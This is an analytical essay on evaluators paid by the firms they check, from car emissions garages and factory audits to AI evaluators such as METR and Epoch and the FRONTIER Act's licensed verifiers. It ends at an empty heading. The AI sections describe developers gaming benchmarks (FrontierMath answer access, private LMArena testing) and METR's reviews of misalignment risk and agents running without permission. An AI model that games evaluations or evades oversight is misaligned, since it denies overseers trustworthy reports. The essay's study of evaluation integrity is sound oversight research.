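Many US states require emissions tests for cars, and most of those states license private garages to do them. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites and found that 27 states used multiple private firms, 11 ran their own stations, one used both, and one licensed a private monopoly.

New York State fixes the price of a car test, which was $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the main study of the state's garages, according to *When good service means bad behavior* (2012), a University of Southern California press release. A garage can earn far more from repairs and servicing, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year. A driver whose car fails may go to another garage for both tests and repairs.

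Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Additional competitors raised the pass rate up to about the sixth. Competition increased leniency most at new garages, which had few regular customers, and less at garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

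To test whether cars in areas with many garages were just cleaner, the researchers used a change in the testing method. Inspectors measured exhaust gases from cars built before 1996, a test that a mechanic can cheat by making temporary adjustments or measuring a different car. From 2004 they tested newer cars by reading the car's own computer, which is harder to manipulate. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Better maintenance would not obviously explain that difference.

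The estimated effect is fairly small, at about 39,000 cars wrongly passed, or one in every 100 that should have failed, according to the press release. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of such cars. The one-in-100 figure probably reflects only the extra leniency linked to competition. Much of the fraud may have other causes, such as bribes. In 2011, for example, New York authorities arrested four inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for cars they had never tested (Automotive Fleet, 2011).

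New York's fixed fee perversely gave garages more reason to compete on leniency, because they could not compete on price. A state-run station or a licensed monopoly would remove that pressure, since drivers would have nowhere else to go, though they might wait longer. Changing the test also helps, but a dishonest inspector can still plug the scanner into another car.

### Who pays the factory auditor

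Clothing brands and other large buyers often require audits of their suppliers' working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

All the auditors worked for the same firm, so differences between strict and lenient firms cannot explain the result. But the audits were not randomly assigned. Buyers may be more willing to pay for an audit when they already suspect a problem, so factories that pay for their own audits could be somewhat better on average.

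Auditors also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had visited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may become too friendly with managers or keep looking for the same problems. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. Changing who pays would not fix these problems, but sending a new and better-trained team could help even if the factory still paid.

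A Harvard summary of a wider review by Short and Toffel describes a similar pattern in financial, regulatory and factory audits. Monitors tend to be more lenient when the company they check pays them directly, when they can sell it other services and when they face more competition.

A buyer that pays for an audit also has a stake in the result. A brand wants to avoid a scandal, but it may also want to keep a cheap supplier. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to keep serious ones out of the report by passing them on orally or in separate emails. The organisation also cites a 2021 study of a supplier to 70 brands, which found that in nearly half of cases the brand required the factory to pay the auditors.

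Audits can miss obvious dangers. A few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan in 2012, auditors certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Some of the workers were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard.

### Energy Star and retesting

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. Until 2011, manufacturers could get it for most kinds of product by reporting their own figures. To test the system, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented four companies and submitted 20 fictitious products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of them won the label, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Two of the invented companies received orders from real businesses.

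Energy Star rejected two products and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. Only four of the 20 products required independent verification. Verification worked in two of those cases because the manufacturer had to use a firm that Energy Star had chosen. In another, GAO avoided verification by falsely declaring that the product met a safety standard for ozone. The two successful cases are consistent with a benefit from letting someone other than the manufacturer choose the evaluator, but they are too few to measure it.

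The investigation examined only how products got the Energy Star label. Officials replied that they relied on tests of products already on sale and on companies reporting their competitors. *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, by Wendt, describes the overhaul that followed. From January 2011, a recognised laboratory had to test each product and a separate certification body had to review the results. Manufacturers could still choose and pay both. They could also use their own laboratory under the certification body's supervision.

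The new system also required certification bodies to retest at least 10% of the models each year, using units from shops or warehouses where possible. Buying a product from a shop prevents the manufacturer from supplying a specially prepared "golden sample". In the rehiring model, if the chance of detection is 10%, honesty is more profitable only when a laboratory would lose more than $4.5 million by being caught, compared with $9 million if the chance is 5%.

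Random retesting is much more likely to catch habitual fraud than to catch a single false report. If a certifier retests 5% of products, a given faulty product has a 5% chance of being retested. If a laboratory has passed 33 faulty products, the chance that at least one is retested is about 82% (1 − 0.95³³). This assumes that retests reliably find the fault. Retesting would not reveal that a laboratory had invented results for a product that happens to be safe. Someone would notice that only by checking the reports themselves.

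It also matters who selects and repeats the tests. Under the FCC's rules, certifiers retest devices they approved themselves and can request the samples directly from the manufacturer. A certifier that finds a fault both upsets a client and casts doubt on its own earlier decision. The colleges that did Gujarat's back-checks had neither problem. The testing company SGS proposed that the FCC choose which devices to retest, and the FCC agreed in April 2026 that it should take a more active role. The FCC also ordered staff to publish significant failures and to clarify the sampling rules, including whether certifiers must retest 5% of their approvals within the same calendar year.

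In May 2025 the EPA told staff it planned to close the Energy Star programme, but Congress continued to fund it for 2026. If the government kept the label but cut the retesting, manufacturers would again face little risk in reporting false figures.

### The PIP breast implant fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 or more women in dozens of countries. From about 2001 it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after doctors reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

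To sell the implants in Europe, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a private organisation that governments authorise to assess medical devices. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, whose job was to examine the design documents and the factory's quality system rather than the implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived and showed them records of the approved gel.

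TÜV Rheinland said it was also a victim, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was convicted of fraud. The evidence does not show that TÜV Rheinland ignored the fraud to keep a client. A strictly independent auditor that announced its visits and tested no implants could also have missed it.

In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had done enough, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court held that it had been negligent.

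The European Commission recommended surprise visits in 2013, and a regulation that took effect in 2021 made them compulsory. Notified bodies must make at least one every five years for the devices that need the fullest assessment, including breast implants, and the manufacturer must not know the schedule. The auditors must test a sample of recent production or check that it matches the approved design, and they can also take samples from the market. PIP's fraud lasted about nine years, so this rule would have required at least one surprise visit in that time.

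### Testers that manufacturers do not pay

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit founded in 1936, buys the products it tests from ordinary shops and accepts no advertising from their makers. Its money comes mainly from subscribers and donors. A manufacturer cannot threaten to withdraw its business, choose which sample is tested, or stop a bad review.

The organisation still has interests of its own. It needs to attract readers, which can encourage striking findings, and it earns commissions when they buy products through links on its website. It can also make serious mistakes. In January 2007 it reported that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed disastrously in crashes at 38 miles per hour. It withdrew the report two weeks later, after the US road safety regulator found that the side-impact tests had simulated crashes at more than 70 miles per hour. The manufacturers and the regulator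 had a strong reason to check the work, and the error came to light quickly because they could compare the results with their own tests.

The German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest, a consumer testing foundation, in 1964. It buys products anonymously, hires outside laboratories to test them and publishes the results in magazines that carry no advertising. Most of its income comes from readers, though it has also received public money. The state has products and companies of its own to protect, so the foundation's independence depends partly on ministers not using this funding to influence it.

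Since 2013, companies have had to pay for a licence to advertise with the foundation's ratings. Companies are more likely to buy a licence for a product with a good rating, which gives the foundation a small financial reason to rate generously. A separate organisation handles the licences, and the foundation decides what to test and how to rate it before any company can apply for one.

Companies that do not pay an evaluator can still sue it. In 2013 Stiftung Warentest gave a Ritter Sport chocolate bar its worst grade, accusing the company of labelling an artificial flavouring as natural. The company won a court order against the claim, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2014. The threat of a lawsuit can make an evaluator more accurate, but it can also discourage an evaluator with little money from publishing justified criticism.

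The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, crashes cars into barriers and rates how well they protect the people inside. Car insurers fund it, so no carmaker can cut its budget over a poor rating. Insurers gain when cars become safer because they pay for injuries and repairs, but they have less reason to care whether a safety feature makes a car more expensive to buy. For some ratings, the institute accepts data from carmakers' own tests and repeats a sample of those tests.

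The ratings appear to reflect real differences in safety. By the institute's own estimate, a driver in a car with the top rating in the original frontal test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car with the lowest rating. The exact figure is uncertain because different kinds of people may buy the two groups of cars.

Carmakers can still design for the test. In 2012 the institute began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for protecting the driver. Only one protected the passenger equally well. The institute responded by adding a passenger-side rating.

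## How AI model evaluators are paid and who controls their reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can buy any car it wants to crash-test. An AI evaluator can also pay to use a model that is on sale, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or records of how its staff use AI. An evaluator that needs any of these depends on the developer even if it takes no money.

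### Where the money comes from

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI evaluators generally rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers, and that the mix varies widely.

| Organisation | Main source of money | Fees or credits from developers | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | No fees, but free use of models | METR, though developers can often redact confidential information |
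| Apollo Research | Early grants from donors; current mix unclear | Unclear | Apollo for its own papers; developers for the summaries in theirs |
| SecureBio | Grants | Fees to cover costs in some cases | SecureBio, after removing dangerous or confidential details |
| AVERI | Donations | Gifts from some developers' employees | AVERI, which does not carry out audits itself |
| Epoch AI | Grants and donations | Fees for some projects | Epoch, which seeks full editorial independence |
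| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | No fees for testing | The institute, within its agreements with developers |

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it relies heavily on free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill the use of their models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and its donors include the UK AI Security Institute.

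In August 2026 METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If a developer stopped giving METR free tokens, it could probably buy them with that money, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

Epoch AI publishes data on AI and tests models. Its *Funders* page lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation. Epoch has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit mainly on its public research, so a developer that took its business elsewhere would cut Epoch's budget for other work. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

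AVERI promotes standards for AI audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from current and former employees of AI developers. METR's rules would forbid some of those donations. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI products and could gain if audits became routine.

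The UK AI Security Institute has by far the largest public budget of these organisations, at £66 million a year according to Brundage and colleagues. It has more than 100 technical staff, while Apollo, which tests whether models deceive people, had about 15 to 20. The institute does not need developers' fees, but it belongs to a government department that has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to promote the use of AI in Britain. Both companies have also contributed to a fund the institute runs for outside research.

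An evaluator that refuses AI developers' fees can still have financial ties to them through donors who invest in those companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving. Epoch has received money from all three organisations, and METR lists the first two among its supporters. No evidence has emerged that these donors influenced any findings, and METR has criticised Anthropic publicly.

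### Private contracts and the need for future access

Developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts individually and keep them confidential, according to Brundage and colleagues. Regulators and the public therefore rarely know what the evaluator could test or whether it was free to publish. Published articles on the Danish drug trials likewise did not mention the sponsor's power over the manuscript.

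Some developers do not name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside assessments without saying who did them. This makes evaluator shopping hard to detect, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it dropped last year's evaluator after a critical report.

Developers take part voluntarily, and evaluators need their cooperation to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might lead developers to withdraw access. They do not measure how often evaluators give in. Several of them work for METR or Apollo and know at first hand how evaluators negotiate with developers, though people who sell or promote audits also have an interest in a larger market for them.

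METR has described the pressure on its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. The terms improved on some of METR's earlier agreements because the companies had no right to approve the final report.

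METR let companies leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to the conclusions. METR says its need for strong working relationships influenced these terms and some of its later decisions. It did not challenge many redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

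A careful editor might have cut those claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. The right to leave silently is more worrying, because readers would never have known if a fifth company had joined the project, seen a damaging draft and withdrawn.

METR's list of publications helps explain why it needs good relations with AI companies. The list includes ten assessments from between October 2025 and early November 2026 that each covered one company's models, reports or systems. Seven concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI, so METR would lose much of this work if it lost access to either company.

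### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that evaluators should receive only the minimum information necessary, under confidentiality agreements and strict security. It wants to protect training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

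A detailed description of a safeguard may help someone get around it. An evaluator that tests a version of a model with fewer safeguards must be able to keep it secure. The forum adds that few organisations can do this work well, and that repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power.

The AI evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen a key that gave access to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator holding the weights of an unreleased model would be a more valuable target.

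These are good reasons to control where evaluators work and what they can copy, but weaker reasons to let the developer alone decide what information is "necessary", because an evaluator may not know that a relevant record exists. The forum's report also says little about who should control publication, and it leaves for future work the question of how to share findings without revealing commercial secrets.

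### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms so that none of them has to bargain alone. In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, AVERI and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, autonomy, reporting and sensitive information. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, helped write the standard and has explained how it complies.

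To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which in every public report. It gives no AI developer organisational or financial control over its work.

Suppose a developer pays SecureBio $200,000 to test a new model's knowledge of viruses. If the tests cost SecureBio $200,000 to run, it makes no profit, so *m* in the rehiring model is zero. The fee may still pay the salaries of staff whom SecureBio could not otherwise keep. SecureBio's published rules do not limit the share of its income that can come from one developer.

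Analytic autonomy means that SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. The developer sees a report before publication to point out confidential business information. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context. SecureBio did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

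An evaluator that is free to choose its methods still needs the right model to test. SecureBio therefore asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, so that it can test what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. If SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so in the public report.

Under its redaction rules, SecureBio removes protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause harm, but developers have no authority to hide poor performance or other unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it must say whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, so readers can at least tell that the published evidence is incomplete.

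The distinction between secret and unfavourable facts does not work when a fact is both. For example, if a safeguard fails against a particular attack, the developer could reasonably object to publishing the details. The report could still include the failure rate, unless the developer considered that confidential too. SecureBio's rules do not specify who would settle such a dispute.

SecureBio also protects the content of its tests. It forbids developers to train models on its questions, keeps some questions entirely private, and reports only overall scores so that developers cannot target individual tasks. A dispute over a mathematics test shows why an evaluator might want such rules.

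### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems so difficult that the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch updated its paper around the same time to disclose that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

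Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch also planned not to give OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, so that it could check the company's results independently.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a different set of problems.

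A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. If engineers compare ten versions of a model on the same problems and release the best, they are partly choosing the version that happens to suit those problems. Using problems the developer has never seen would prevent this, but an agreement not to train on the answers would not.

OpenAI funded a useful public test that might not have existed otherwise. The problems came from other terms of the deal, which gave OpenAI access to the answers and restricted disclosure. Epoch AI could have accepted the same fee while keeping more of the problems private and naming its funder from the start. It now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements on access to data. Epoch lists more FrontierMath work for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data.

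### Private testing on LMArena

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a score for each model, similar to a chess rating. A lead of 100 points means users prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

Developers could also test unreleased models on the site without publishing the scores. In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions in the months before it released Llama 4. They argued that large developers could test many versions and publish only the best result. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models competed on the leaderboard.

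A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Credit ratings are inflated for the same reason when issuers shop around for the highest one.

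LMArena replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find the versions people preferred. It also said that new votes kept arriving after a model's release, so a lucky early score would not last. That answers the problem of luck well, provided the public score relies on enough new votes.

Separating profit from control does not address developers who tune a model to please LMArena's voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, took second place on the LMArena leaderboard. The public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own policies.

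The site's founders turned it into a company that spring and raised $100 million from investors. In September 2025 it began selling evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses, and by December its sales were running at about $30 million a year. The company says that customers cannot pay for a better place on the public leaderboard.

The private tests that Singh and colleagues criticised took place before LMArena began selling this service, so its fees cannot explain them. Developers' control over which results became public was enough to create the problem. Now that LMArena sells the service, it also depends on revenue from businesses that its decisions affect. Even if no customer can buy votes, the company still decides how many private versions a developer can test and when to remove a model.

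### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR takes no fees from Anthropic, so its reviews of the company are a good test of how much control a developer can have over a review without paying for it. In its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR later explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that these projects were informal pilots and should not be called audits.

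By October 2026 METR could publish much more, though sometimes only with the developer's permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it.

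METR made small changes to the wording and methods of its review after Anthropic commented on a draft, but it did not change its conclusions. It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

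The review shows that a developer with a veto will sometimes accept criticism, but not how often, because readers see only the reviews that a developer allows to be published. Drug research has the same problem when companies leave trials unpublished.

METR published two more reviews on November 5, after a longer investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered.

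One of the two reviews checked Anthropic's claims about AI speeding up its research, for which the company's safety policy includes an early warning threshold. Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

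In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator that had seen only the public report could not have discovered how it differed from the private one.

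In the other review, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

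Because the range is so wide, readers have good reason to want the underlying evidence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

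Anthropic's reason is plausible on both safety and commercial grounds, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. The redactions did not hide the main finding, which was not reassuring. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside researcher who suspects METR chose the wrong one cannot repeat the analysis without Anthropic's permission.

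## What AI laws and bills require of evaluators' independence

METR had to negotiate with Anthropic over what its reviews could reveal, but a law could set such terms for every developer. The most detailed U.S. attempt is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

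The bill's requirements depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, would need an outside audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would need the annual audit and continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers.

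### Annual audits under the FRONTIER Act

Each large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks. The annual audit would check whether the developer follows its framework. A developer that promised little could therefore pass easily, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The developer would choose and pay its auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, such as shares. The results could not affect whether or how much the auditor was paid, so the auditor could not earn a bonus for a clean report. The developer could still replace the auditor the following year.

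Sarbanes-Oxley bars company auditors from selling many other services to their clients. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause has no such ban. A developer could pay a firm $1 million for the audit and $5 million for security advice, unless regulators or courts decided that a consulting contract counts as a "financial interest", a term the bill does not define. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a firm cannot audit a very large online platform if, in the previous year, it sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit, and it must promise not to sell such services for a year afterwards. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

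The auditor would have a right of access to any records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer could require it to work on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor would give its report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer would have to justify its redactions and send the government the unredacted text.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

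An IVO would judge both whether a developer follows its own rules and whether its precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could agree that a model would slightly help a bioterrorist, yet disagree about how much to value its medical uses. A developer could learn which verifiers tend to be optimistic and hire one of them.

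The bill leaves that choice to the developer, as long as the IVO has a licence. It does not regulate the IVO's fee, and its ban on pay that depends on the result covers only the annual audit. Later regulations would determine whether an IVO could accept a bonus for a favourable report.

Developers would lose much of their control over scope and method. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit its proposed methods to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to find them adequate. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. Developers would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and any security rules they imposed would have to be narrowly tailored. The report would describe any material limits on access.

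Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate. It must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted version of the report. If the IVO concludes that the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

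METR's agreement with four AI companies allowed any of them to suppress a finished report by silently leaving the project. Simultaneous delivery would prevent a developer from doing this. But the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, so the two could still negotiate over the findings before the government saw them.

The public would depend more on the developer. The published version could omit information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy and a few other interests, and it would have to describe and justify the omissions. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would review it. The bill does not give the IVO a right to request such a review or to publish its own report. It also exempts these reports from freedom of information requests.

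The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings by reproducing them. But the bill does not require a different IVO to carry it out, and an IVO that repeated its own assessment would have an obvious reason to reach the same answer.

### Losing a licence and immunity from lawsuits

The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations or omissions in their reports. But its fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. The main penalty for an IVO would be losing its licence.

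The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry, departed from its approved methods in a way that seriously impaired its work, or verified models that turned out to be inadequately protected. An IVO could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to implement. This exception rewards honest warnings, but it could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of.

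In the rehiring model, an honest report cost the evaluator $450,000 in expected future business. Few companies are likely to meet the bill's definition of "very large", so an IVO might have only two other clients. If each were worth $900,000, losing its licence would cost the IVO $1.8 million, and the chance of detecting a dishonest report would have to be at least 25% to keep it honest. With ten other clients of the same value, the chance would have to be at least 5%.

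Lawsuits could deter false reports, but the bill largely rules out such suits. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the licensed IVO that had assessed it only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If a cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage without injuring anyone, its victims could not sue the IVO even if it had lied.

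Some immunity is defensible because a verifier with 20 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and the threat of such a claim might keep careful organisations out of the market. But the bill could have limited damages for honest mistakes without protecting deliberate lies about property risks. In the model, immunity lowers *L*, the evaluator's loss if someone exposes a false report, as the 1995 securities law lowered it for accountants.

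### Rules the bill leaves to regulators

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. The bill requires "adequate independence" from the AI industry but does not cap the share of its income an IVO may earn from one developer.

Limiting the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client would be difficult. If an IVO had three equally valuable clients, each would supply a third of its income from verification. A limit of 20% would force it to find at least two more clients or another source of money. The rules could also ban consulting and results-based pay. They probably could not replace the developer's choice with a lottery, since the bill requires each developer to retain an IVO. Large developers' registration fees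 would cover the cost of the register, not the assessments.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the market for IVOs and any threats to their independence, so Congress would at least learn if the rules were too weak.

Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If the rules took 180 days and the first licence another six months, developers would not have to hire one until about two years after the bill became law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for private assurance would take years to develop.

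### The bill's prospects and its rivals

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it, said it would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. In August, one of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

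Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had led the bill with Obernolte, released a summary of a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it still relies on IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so H.R. 9925 will almost certainly expire and its supporters will have to start again.

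Two rival proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with IVOs helping to evaluate it. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals but criticise the 18-month delay before most of it would take effect.

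The White House has acted faster than Congress. A body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline gives developers a reason to choose an auditor that can start quickly, and few auditors are experienced.

### Certificates that protect companies in court

In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a law creating a voluntary multiyear pilot, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that an IVO's certification would help companies defend themselves in court but would not fully shield them from liability. Developers would typically choose and pay the IVO.

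California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have gone further. It could have shielded developers from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the IVO model.

Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it also makes certification by a lenient IVO more valuable. If certification cost a developer $1 million and saved it $20 million in expected damages, the developer would have a strong reason to avoid any IVO that might refuse to certify it. Connecticut's partial protection reduces this problem, because a court could still hold a certified company liable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a favourable assessment would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

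### Existing laws in California and New York City

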